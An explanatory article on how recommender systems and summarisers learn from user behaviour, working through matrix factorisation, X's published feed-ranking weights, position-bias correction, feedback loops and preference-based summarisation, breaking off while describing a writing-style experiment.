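# Systems that learn from user behaviour: how recommenders and summarisers adapt to people, and why their choices are hard to audit or explain

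## What does it mean to learn from behaviour?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as the videos in a feed, the products on a shop's front page or the songs in a playlist. A summariser condenses reports, messages or events for a reader. Either can run on fixed rules, but many learn from their users in a fairly narrow sense. The program stores a set of numbers, uses them to predict what people will do, and adjusts them to bring its predictions closer to what people did.

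For example, the short-video app TikTok collects data for its For You feed even from users who never press a button, because it records how long each video stays on screen. TikTok's public description of the feed lists videos watched, finished and skipped among the inputs, and viewing time among the things its models predict. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up 100 bot accounts, gave them interests such as dance or astrology, and had them linger over matching videos and swipe past the rest. The only other information the bots supplied was a location and a birthdate. Tubefilter (2021) reported the Journal's finding that the algorithm could identify a new user's interests in under two hours.

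A system can also learn from how people write weekly reports. Kumar, Garera and Rudnicky (2007), in *Learning from the Report-writing Behavior of Individuals*, built a briefing system and tested it in a university project course, where student group leaders wrote weekly reports for their instructors based on their team members' individual reports. The system recorded which items each leader selected and built a model to predict the contents of later reports, with the aim of eventually producing a first draft. Its predictions improved as it recorded more choices. The models differed from one leader to the next, though not completely.

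The viewer's pause over a video and the group leader's choice to keep an item for a report are both behavioural signals, which are recorded user actions from which a system learns. Nobody asked either person what they wanted. Keeping an item is the better signal because the leader has presumably read it and judged it fit for the instructor, while a viewer who pauses may have looked away to answer a question.

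### From star ratings to recorded actions

Researchers sort these signals by how directly they express a preference. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user states, such as three stars out of five or a press on a "Not interested" button. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from a user's actions, such as clicking, buying something or watching a video to the end. Papers classify some signals differently. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, counts a like as explicit, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) groups likes with clicks and skips as implicit and reserves "explicit" for questionnaire answers. The survey's usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of "explicit", since someone who presses "like" means to express an opinion.

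For much of the 2000s, research concentrated on explicit feedback, such as ratings. The Netflix Prize, for example, rewarded whoever could predict people's film ratings with the smallest error. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by five Spotify researchers, says the field turned to implicit signals when the mobile web arrived, and clicks, scrolls, purchases and dwell time (how long someone spends looking at an item) became its main data.

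Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give three reasons why the field moved from ratings to behaviour. Behaviour comes in far greater volume than ratings. It involves no rating scale to interpret, whereas one person's four stars may be another person's three. And it reflects what people do instead of what they say. Gamba and colleagues credit all three reasons to an influential paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, but that paper supports only the point about volume. It describes explicit ratings as the high-quality input and warns that viewing and buying frequencies also run on very different scales for different people. It adds that anyone who tracks behaviour can only guess at the motives behind it, since a shopper may be buying a gift and a television may be playing to someone who is asleep.

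In moving from ratings to clicks, the field lost a clear record of dislike, such as a one-star rating. A user who doesn't click on an item may have disliked it, never seen it, or had no time that evening. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) applies this point from recommender research to academic ebook collections, arguing that a library cannot take an unopened ebook as evidence that nobody wanted it. Clicks also depend on how the system presents items. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, describes how users click more often on items near the top of a list, whatever their relevance, so a model trained on raw clicks overrates items that an earlier model ranked highly.

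Platforms record plenty of skips, but a skip doesn't reliably show lack of interest. A fast scroll can just as easily come from inattention or from the setting. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty, though it still proposes training on such signals. Leaving an item out of a briefing is also ambiguous, because the writer may have thought it unimportant or may have known that the reader had already heard it.

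A recorded action is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. Most proxies in this field measure engagement, the interactions a platform counts, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Designers can swap one proxy for another, as YouTube did around 2011 and 2012 when it stopped optimising mainly for clicks and turned to watch time. Gamba and colleagues describe two explanations that people give for the change. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that a video had delivered what it promised. The other is that longer sessions carried more advertising. Both can be true, and researchers still dispute whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards.

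### One learning step by hand

The method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2008 is simple enough to work through on paper. It is a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's behaviour from the behaviour of many. TikTok explains that if another user engaged with two of the same videos as you, its system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that user engaged with. This requires only a record of who engaged with which videos, not a description of the videos themselves.

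Matrix factorisation is one way to learn from behaviour. It starts with a table that has a row for every user, a column for every item, and zeros nearly everywhere. The method gives each user and each item a vector, a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, it takes the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

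Hu and colleagues worked with television, where *r* was the number of times a viewer had watched a programme in full, so that 0.7 meant 70 per cent of it. They drew two quantities out of *r*. Preference, *p*, is 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 if not. Confidence, *c*, expresses how far to trust that 1 or 0:

c = 1 + αr

They found that α = 40 worked well. A programme the viewer never watched then has a confidence of 1, one full viewing gives 41, and two give 81. Repeated viewing increases confidence in the preference but not the preference itself. This is sensible because someone may watch her favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week.

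The method then looks for vectors that make the following sum as small as possible, taken over every pair of user and item:

c × (p − inner product)², plus a penalty λ on large numbers in the vectors

An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that a service carries a baking contest with the vector (1, 0) and a documentary about restaurants with the vector (1, 1). A viewer has watched the contest once and the documentary never. Call her own vector (a, b). Her predicted preference is a for the contest and a + b for the documentary. With λ set to 1, the quantity to minimise is

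41(1 − a)² + 1(0 − a − b)² + a² + b²

At the minimum, the slope is zero in both directions, which gives two equations, 43a + b = 41 and a + 2b = 0. Solving them gives a = 0.96 and b = −0.48, so the model predicts 0.96 for the contest and 0.48 for the documentary. The record holds a zero for the documentary, but the prediction is nearly a half because the documentary shares its first number with something she watched and because the zero has only 1/41 of the weight of the viewing.

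Changing the record changes the result:

| What the system knows | Confidence, contest | Confidence, documentary | Predicted, contest | Predicted, documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She watched a tenth of the contest | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| She watched the contest once | 41 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| She watched the contest twice | 81 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| She watched the contest once and firmly dislikes the documentary | 41 | 41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

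Viewing data alone can never produce the bottom row. A viewer who can't stand restaurant documentaries and a viewer who has never come across this documentary leave identical records, so the model gives both 0.48.

In practice the item vectors are unknown too. The method starts with provisional item vectors and solves for every user's vector as above, then fixes the user vectors and solves for the items. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle, after about ten rounds. Hu and colleagues ran this on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, with some 17,000 programmes, and tested it on the following week. They left out programmes a household had already watched, because repeats are easy to predict. For each of the other programmes a household watched, they recorded how far down that household's ranked list the model had placed it. Random ordering would average 50 per cent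 of the way down. Ranking by popularity alone averaged 16.46 per cent, a method based on similarity between programmes 10.74 per cent, and their own method 8.35 per cent with 200 numbers in each vector.

The separate confidence term improved this result. With 100 numbers per vector, a model that treated the amount of viewing directly as preference scored 13.40 per cent, one that used ones and zeros without confidence scored 10.49, and the full method scored 8.56, where lower is better. Some of the gain may also come from the researchers' own judgements about what viewing meant. For the television data, they replaced the simple formula for *c* with a logarithmic one because some boxes had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme. They also gave less weight to programmes that followed without a channel change, halving the weight of the third programme in a row and reducing that of the fifth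 almost to zero.

Hu and colleagues also pointed out that the test measured how well a model predicts what people will do next, whereas a good recommender should lead people to things they would otherwise have missed. They saw no way to measure that without in-depth user studies and surveys.

### What the learning does, and who can check it

Hu and colleagues could not track how viewers reacted to the recommendations. A platform that can has a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the behaviour it is next trained on. In the example, the service would put the baking contest at the top of the screen, making the viewer more likely to watch it again. If she did, her confidence score would rise from 41 to 81. The documentary, further down, would keep its zero. Islam describes the aggregate result as a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which items that get more exposure collect more interactions,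 which bring them more exposure. A briefing tool could fall into the same cycle once it starts writing drafts, because a manager who edits a draft is working with material the tool has already selected.

This kind of learning plainly affects what people see. It is much harder to establish whether it also changes what they think, do or come to want, and the answer depends more on experiments than on the mathematics.

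What a system has learned about someone may also be hard to check. The viewer in the example has the profile (0.96, −0.48), and neither number is labelled "baking". A working system stores many more such numbers, also unlabelled. Hu and colleagues observed that a user's vector combines all her past actions, so a recommendation can't be traced directly to any one of them. However, they found a way to rewrite each prediction as a sum of contributions from programmes already watched. For the three recommendations they printed, all for one viewer, the top five programmes accounted for 35 to 40 per cent of the prediction, and the rest came from many programmes that each contributed less.

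A system is opaque when a person affected by it, or checking it, cannot find out why it made a choice. Unlabelled vectors are one cause, and commercial secrecy is another, which matters more as systems become more complex. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how large platforms now rank items by combining predictions of many different user reactions. These platforms rarely give outsiders access to their models.

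Outsiders can still run an audit, a systematic test of a system's behaviour or construction against a stated question or standard. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how far TikTok users can steer their own feeds. They created accounts, trained them on cooking, fitness or sports betting, and copied each account's viewing history onto fresh ones, so that several started with the same history. They then had some copies skip videos on the topic and others mark them "Not interested". Both actions reduced the amount of such material in the feed, and the button usually reduced it more. Because the copies shared a history, the researchers could attribute the difference to the signal they had changed, without access to TikTok's models.

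## How does a recommender turn behaviour into a ranked feed?

The model that gave the restaurant documentary 0.48 produced a single number for each viewer and programme. A social network has a bigger job, because its users can react to a post in dozens of ways and it has to choose a few dozen posts out of millions each time someone opens the app. The best place to see how this works is X, formerly Twitter, which has published code for its For You feed several times since 2023. The fullest release came on 13 August 2026. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the code, that release added the numerical settings X uses in its working system.

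Suppose a gardener with a few hundred followers posts a question asking why her tomatoes have split. A man who doesn't follow her but often replies to gardening posts opens the app six hours later.

### Finding and filtering candidates

X runs several searches for him at once. One, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts he follows, so it misses the tomato post. Phoenix, X's machine-learning system, can find it. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes the retrieval part of Phoenix as two networks. One turns a user's details and past reactions into a vector, and the other turns each post into a vector. The system then returns the posts whose vectors have the largest inner product with his.

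Hu and colleagues used the same operation to match viewers to television programmes, but they calculated each viewer's vector during training. X's network computes a user's vector when he opens the app, so replying to three posts about greenhouses in the morning can change what the search returns in the afternoon. Besides recent actions, the network uses a lasting vector stored for each user, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough of the August code whose writer used AI to trace it.

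The searches bring in a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, the man's own posts, posts he has already seen, posts from accounts he has blocked or muted, and posts containing words he has muted. Antipov also gives a 48-hour age limit, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit depends on where a post came from. The tomato post passes all of these filters.

### Predicting each reaction

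Phoenix then ranks what is left with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had released openly. The transformer takes in the man's past actions (likes, replies and shares), followed by the candidate posts. A mechanism called attention sets how much each past action counts towards the prediction for a given candidate. His old replies about tomato blight will probably count for more here than a like on a football clip.

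For each post, the model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each action the user might take. X's May notes list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking.

At this stage, X prevents the candidates from affecting one another's scores, so the prediction for the tomato post depends on the man's history and the post itself, not on the rest of the batch. X can therefore store and reuse scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a cache that holds up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed. But the ranking model can't detect that ten of its top candidates are all about tomatoes, so a later step has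 to deal with repetition.

### From probabilities to a score

To put posts in order, X needs one number for each. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

X's 2023 weights, now superseded, show how much depends on this step. *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited an earlier version of X's code, cite the same proportions, with a reply weighted 27 times as heavily as a like and a reply that the author engages with weighted 150 times as heavily.

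Suppose that the tomato post competes with a photograph of a giant pumpkin from someone the man follows. The probabilities below are invented.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(reply the author answers) | Score with 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin photograph | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.075 = 0.19 |
| Tomato question | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 + 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.59 |

The user is two and a half times as likely to like the photograph as the question, but the question scores three times as high. The model only predicted what he would do, and people at Twitter decided that a conversation was worth more than a like.

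X has changed the weights since. Antipov lists the August 2026 values. The only available figures for a later release, from after 24 November 2026, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a creator, interprets the code with the help of the AI model Claude. These figures have not been independently confirmed.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
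| Open the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Repost | 1 | not given |
| Reply | 5 | not given |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Antipov's list has no separate weight for a reply that the author answers. Counting only likes and replies, the photograph scores 0.075 and the question 0.12 under the August weights. The question still wins, but by much less, and the negative weights could easily reverse the result. The question would lose its lead if the man were about a tenth of a percentage point more likely to press "Not interested" on it than on the photograph.

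The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. X explained this in a comment added to the code the day after it published the weights, because people had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so their negative weight has to be large to affect the score noticeably. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

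Likewise, the weight of 20 on copied links can't by itself show that the system optimises mainly for shares. If one viewer in 2,000 copies a post's link, that term adds 0.01, less than half of what a 5 per cent chance of a like adds. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's analysis, had drawn that conclusion from the weight.

Divisive posts can spread because the system predicts each person's reactions separately. Someone who often responds to inflammatory posts and never blocks their authors gets a low predicted chance of blocking, so these posts keep scoring well for that person, whatever other people think of them. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer's walkthrough of the January 2026 code, gives this explanation, but it also includes a misleading example. It multiplies 10,000 likes and 100 blocks by made-up weights to show the likes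 outweighing the blocks, although the published formula doesn't count likes and blocks as votes.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X also adds 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing, but gives no weight to whether someone stops at the post. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. This is not a strict exchange rate, according to the walkthrough, because it depends on how the model scales its predictions.

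Changes to the weights are also easy to misread, because the order of the feed depends on their relative sizes. Multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order unchanged. Mick reports four increases in the penalty for "Not interested" between August and the later release, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, although it grew relative to the weight of copying a link, which stayed at 20.

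X sometimes changes the weight for particular posts. In the August code, the reply weight for an original post rises by 15, to 20, if its author and the viewer follow each other. If the photographer and the man followed each other, the pumpkin would score 0.15 and rank above the question. Mick also describes labels for posts that push people to reply. A note from X says that predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their ranking, so a tomato question with that label would keep little more than its points for likes. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because the final switch for it is missing from the public code.

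### Adjusting the list

X then adjusts the summed scores in several ways. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the tomato question from 0.12 to 0.09, still ahead of the photograph at 0.075. It applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts from accounts he does follow.

Another rule stops one author from filling the feed. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent. These percentages fit a simple formula, where *k* is the number of posts by the same author already ranked higher:

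multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

If the gardener had another post higher up, her question would fall to 0.056 and the photograph would overtake it.

A discount would raise a negative total instead of lowering it. For example, −0.2 multiplied by 0.75 is −0.15. X therefore rescales negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but below every post with a positive total.

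X then selects a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts, using a method that favours high scores but penalises similarity between posts. A setting of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives more weight to the scores. This step can reduce the surplus of tomato posts. Fifty posts go forward, more than the 35 the man gets, because later checks for spam, violence and other problems may remove some. The checks are stricter for accounts he doesn't follow, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 that no longer apply once he follows the author. Finally, X may move posts around so that advertisements don't appear beside unsuitable ones.

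People chose the weights, the discount for unfamiliar accounts and the balance between score and variety. These choices qualify X's claim, in its May notes, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, though the claim may be true of the inputs to the ranking model.

### What the training data leave out

Users can only react to what a platform shows them. If X never shows the man a post about beekeeping, it has no evidence of whether he would like one.

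Even so, a model needs some examples of rejection to learn from. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, looked for them in data from 10,000 customer-support conversations and nine products at the software company Intuit. They counted a refusal as known if an agent had offered a product and the customer hadn't bought it within 30 days, and treated the outcome as unknown if nobody had offered it. They then looked for patterns in the known outcomes that went with fewer purchases of a particular product, such as a low bank balance combined with low direct deposits, and used these to choose likely refusals among the unknown cases. When they tested the method on known outcomes they had held back, 94.9 per cent of the cases it chose were non-purchases.

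This was a relative improvement of 7.5 per cent over simpler ways of choosing, which must have done fairly well already because most offers end without a sale. Training on the chosen cases also gave a 12.5 per cent improvement over choosing at random on a standard measure of how well the model picked out buyers. The method still assumes that customers who never received an offer resemble those who did. This may not be true, because agents presumably don't make offers at random, and a test on people who received offers can't show whether it is.

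Platforms can also correct for the extra clicks that Islam describes at the top of a list. A simple model separates looking from liking. Let *e* be the probability that a user looks at a given position, and *r* the probability that the user clicks on the item after looking. Then

P(click) = e × r

The platform records the click but wants to know *r*. The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which comes from survey statistics. A pollster who reached only half as many young people as planned can count each of their answers twice. Here the propensity is *e*, and the platform divides each click by the probability that the user looked at the position where it happened. Over *n* showings of an item, the estimate is

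r ≈ (1/n) × Σ (click ÷ e)

where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0.

Suppose a post in first place gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, and a post in fifth place gets 40 from 1,000. The first post seems more appealing, with a raw click rate of 10 per cent against 4 per cent. But if every user looks at first place and only one in five looks as far as fifth, each click on the fifth post should count as five. The estimated appeal of the two posts is then 10 per cent and 20 per cent, so the lower post should move up.

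The correction fails when *e* is zero, because a post that nobody saw has no clicks to reweight. Very small values of *e* make the estimates unstable. At a position that one user in a hundred sees, 1,000 showings produce about ten looks and each click counts as a hundred, so one click gives an estimate of 10 per cent and two clicks give 20. Engineers often cap the weights to steady the estimates, but this brings back some of the original bias.

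The platform also has to know *e*. If two users in five had really looked at fifth place, the lower post's figure would be 10 per cent and the two posts would tie. A platform can measure *e* by swapping positions at random on a small share of visits, though this gives some people a worse list. Even then, the model holds only if position affects nothing except whether people look. Some people click on the top item because they trust the ranking, and dividing by *e* does not remove that advantage.

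### How popular items stay popular

In a feedback loop, these distortions build up. Suppose two songs are equally appealing, so that one in ten people who notice either song plays it. By chance, the first has 11 plays and the second has 9. A chart ranks them by plays. Of the 1,000 people who visit each day, all notice the top song, but only 200 notice the one below.

The top song gains about 100 plays a day and the other gains about 20. After ten days the totals are 1,011 and 209, and the top song's share has risen from 55 per cent to 83. One in ten people who notice either song still plays it, but a model trained on the raw totals would score the first song far higher. Inverse propensity weighting would recover the songs' equal appeal, because the second song's 200 new plays divided by 0.2 is 1,000, the same as the first song's. If the chart had room for only one song, though, the second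 would gain no plays, and the weighting would have nothing to correct.

How fast the gap grows depends on how much more attention the higher place gets. If the chart instead gave each song a share of attention equal to its share of past plays, the leader would on average keep its 55 per cent, and its lucky early lead would last without growing. Most feeds are closer to the case where the gap grows, because the top of a screen gets far more attention than anything a user has to scroll to.

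Platforms can weaken the loop by giving new items some exposure before they attract engagement. In X's August code, a post can qualify for this exposure if it has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. The gardener's question is eligible. X can lift one such post in a feed to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place. According to Mick, the follower limit in the later release is 50,000, and the trial lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views. He adds that early likes help decide which post gets the trial, so some of the loop remains.

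### Recommenders built like language models

In 2025 and 2026, platforms began adding large language models to this process. According to Partridge, Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X to match them with users. Bekavac and Mayer found Grok's labels in the 2025 code for moderation and ranking. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

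Companies are combining the two technologies in more than one way. X's ranking model borrows the design of a language model but produces probabilities of likes and replies instead of text. A separate service sorts posts into categories by content and checks them for spam and violations of X's policies. X has kept some of this private. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the private parts include the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules.

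A generative recommender drops the separate steps of searching and scoring. Each item gets a code of a few symbols, and similar items share their first symbols. A transformer learns to continue a user's history with the code of the next item, much as a language model continues a sentence with the next word. For the man in the example, it might produce a symbol common to gardening posts, then one common to vegetable posts, and finally one that identifies the tomato question.

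This design helps with new items, because the system can work out a post's code from its content before anyone has reacted to it. But a pure version has no list of probabilities for engineers to weight. If they want replies to count for more than likes, they have to train the model to favour posts that earn replies, which makes the choice harder to find afterwards. The design also does not solve the problem of exposure, because a model trained to continue people's histories learns from whatever earlier systems showed them.

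Facebook's newest tools add users' stated preferences to the evidence from their behaviour. Meta's October announcement, *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), describes a page where users can add and manage the topics they want to see. After pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they may also be asked to explain in their own words what they liked or disliked. Meta says large language models make this possible by combining the typed text with what the ranking system has already inferred from behaviour. It promises that recommendations will change within the same session.

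A typed sentence such as "No more restaurant shows" would distinguish the two otherwise indistinguishable viewers in the baking example. It is unclear how much it would change the feed, because Meta has published no test of the new tools and no figure for how much a typed request counts relative to the thousands of behavioural signals its ranking also uses.

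## How does a summarising system learn what its reader wants?

A briefing tool gets far less evidence about each user than X or Facebook does. In the 2007 study at Carnegie Mellon University, each student group leader made one set of choices a week. The system used features to predict which items a leader would keep, a feature being any property of an item that helps with that prediction. Kumar and colleagues found that the leaders' choices, even though there were few of them, could adjust the importance of features the designers had picked in advance and, with hints collected through the interface, help the system discover new ones, some of them particular to one leader. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model fitted to everybody's data at once might produce reports that some individuals would not accept.

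In his talk *A learning-based approach to summarization*, Alexander Rudnicky, who worked on the study, pointed out that people disagree about what makes a good summary. He proposed judging a summariser by how quickly it learns to summarise as one particular person does, instead of by comparing its output with a standard answer.

The system learned from the person who wrote the report, though, not the one who read it. A leader who kept an item was guessing what the instructors wanted to know.

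### The Briefing Assistant

Carnegie Mellon's next tool, the Briefing Assistant, drafted short status reports from records of what people had done. *RADAR* (2008), by Freed, Carbonell and colleagues, describes the larger system it belonged to, a software assistant for people with too much email. The researchers tested the system by asking people to take over a fictional academic conference from an organiser who could no longer do the job. An email then asked for a status report on topics such as expected attendance, rescheduled sessions and the food for the keynote lunch.

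*Non-textual Event Summarization by Applying Machine Learning to Template-based Language Generation* (Kumar, Das and colleagues, 2009) explains how the Briefing Assistant drafted the reply. The larger system logged each task created or completed. Small programs searched the log and the emails for patterns, such as how many sessions had moved, and used them to fill in ready-made sentences. A ranking model recommended the four most relevant sentences, and the user could keep these or pick others from the full list.

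The designers wrote the sentence templates after studying briefings from an earlier experiment. The templates covered nine categories of information, so anything else was excluded before learning began. *Automatic Extraction of Briefing Templates*, by Das, Kumar and Rudnicky, presents ways to derive templates automatically from human-written reports, but the 2009 team had so few sample briefings that it wrote its templates by hand.

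To train the ranking model, eleven members of the wider project used the system while its recommendations were still random. Each picked the best four sentences and judged how useful the others were. The team trained one model per person and averaged the eleven predictions. It tested 77 combinations of learning method and number of features, each time training on ten people's data and predicting the eleventh person's choices.

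The people in the final test were new to the system, so it had no data on their habits. It adapted to the events of the session and the request in the email, using the judgement of eleven other people for both.

| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 54 | 47 |
| People who wrote a briefing with the tool | 29 | 43 |
| People in the analysis | 29 | 39 |
| Recall, exact sentence | 0.67 | about 0.89 |
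| Recall, category of information | 0.77 | about 0.93 |
| Average time | 83 seconds | 62 seconds |

Recall here is the share of a user's chosen sentences that the tool had recommended. The baseline is high because both versions of the tool used the email to work out which categories to cover. Kumar and colleagues reported gains of 33 per cent for exact sentences and 21 per cent for categories, without saying whether these were relative gains or percentage points. They must be relative, which gives the 0.89 and 0.93 in the table. Gains in percentage points would put recall at 1.00 for exact sentences and 0.98 for categories, but recall for categories cannot be the lower of the two, because every exact match is also a category match.

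Three judges scored briefings written with learning 3.6 per cent higher than those written without it, a small but statistically significant difference. The team's explanation was that people without the learned recommendations could still find good sentences in the full list but needed longer. However, the difference in time was not statistically significant. The team had also left out four people in the learning group who took more than eight minutes. Including them would have raised that group's average to more than 100 seconds, longer than the average without learning. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since 25 of the 54 people without learning never wrote a briefing with the tool, compared with four of the 47 people with learning.

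Recall also can't distinguish good prediction from acceptance of a default. It rises just as much when a user accepts four adequate suggestions to save time as when the tool predicts the user's four favourites. Both groups saw suggestions, so a fixed habit of accepting them would not explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.89. But people may accept a default more readily when it looks plausible. To measure prediction alone, the team would have had to collect choices from people who saw no recommendations.

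### Learning from comparisons

The Briefing Assistant chose from a short list of sentences. A system that can combine any sentences from its sources, or write its own, can produce far more summaries than people could judge. Researchers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements to score summaries, then use its scores to train the summariser.

Each judgement is usually a choice between two summaries. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, turned such choices into scores with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If *U* is a summary's score, the probability that the reader prefers A to B is

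P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

If summaries A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the reader chooses A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of the choices the reader made.

Suppose a resident reads summaries of council meetings about a new car park. Summary A reports the vote and summary B reports the cost. The model adds a weight *v* to the score of a summary that mentions the vote and a weight *c* to the score of one that mentions the cost. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives A and B an equal chance of being picked. The resident picks A. With a step size of 1, the model raises *v* by 0.5, the probability it had given to the summary she rejected, and lowers *c* by the same amount. It now assigns a 73 per cent probability to her picking A over B.

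After this step, a summary that reports both the vote and the cost scores 0, and one that reports only the vote scores 0.5, so a summariser trained on these scores would leave out the cost. The resident never asked for that, and she may want both but think the vote matters more. If the system next asks her to choose between a summary with only the vote and one with both, and she picks the one with both, *c* rises to 0.12 and including the cost raises a summary's score.

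Much depends on which pairs of summaries the reader compares. Gao and colleagues' system uses active learning to select the pairs likely to be most informative. It learns from the reader's choices how to score summaries, then practises assembling them one source sentence at a time. Each completed summary receives a score, and the system adjusts its later choices to earn a higher one. In their tests, ten comparisons were enough to produce better summaries than non-interactive systems and an earlier interactive method. An earlier machine-translation system had needed hundreds of thousands of choices from a simulated user.

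Gao and colleagues trained a separate model for each topic and reader. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI instead pooled comparisons from many people to train a reward model for a large language model. Pooling provides much more data, but the summariser learns one standard for everybody. Gao and colleagues argued that a single standard works badly because importance depends on the topic and the reader. Lee Harvey Oswald belongs in any summary of President Kennedy's assassination, but he matters less in one about Kennedy's childhood.

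Researchers disagree about how much work these comparisons involve. Gao and colleagues found that users could compare summaries easily and reliably, but Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak (2024) argue that comparing them over several rounds can take more effort than reading the documents. Their system, *SumRecom*, treats summarising as a recommendation problem and asks about concepts instead, such as whether the reader cares more about cancer treatment or cancer symptoms. Readers can answer such questions quickly, but their answers show what they want the summary to cover, not whether they would find the finished text clear.

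### Learning from clicks and edits

Readers also provide evidence in ordinary use. Yan, Nie and Li (2011), in *Summarize What You Are Interested In*, built a news summariser that learned from clicks on its sentences. It scored each possible summary as

score = coverage of the articles + δ × variety + λ × match with the reader's clicks

The designers choose λ, and a larger value favours the reader's interests over the main content of the articles. Suppose a general summary of the BP oil spill scores 0.48 for coverage and 0.30 for its match with the reader's clicks, while a summary focused on drilling mud scores 0.40 and 0.45. If the two are equally varied, the system chooses the general summary when λ is below about 0.53 and the drilling mud summary when λ is above that.

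Readers seldom click on more than a tenth of the sentences in a summary, so Yan and colleagues spread the effect of each click to related phrases. Three evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the competing methods, but the system did only about as well as its best competitor on a standard measure of word overlap with human-written summaries.

An edit gives more information than a click because it shows the version the user would prefer. *A meeting browser that learns* (Ehlen, Purver and Niekrasz, 2007) describes a system that picked out topics and action items from recorded meetings. It learned from users when they corrected, deleted or confirmed an action item.

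Language models can also describe a user's preferences in words. In 2024, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced a framework for this called PRELUDE. The model writes a summary or an email, the user revises it, and the model compares the two versions to infer what the user prefers. It then applies those preferences to the next text. The aim is to reduce editing effort, which researchers can measure by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports that the 2024 team found the least editing when the model retrieved examples from similar contexts and inferred preferences in a separate step before writing.

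Gröner and Chiou tested simplified versions of the method on summaries of Wikipedia articles, first with the language model GPT-4o as the user and then with people. Users had to edit each summary to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the system put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries into its prompt. Another kept a written list of preferences and updated it after every edit, and a third didn't learn.

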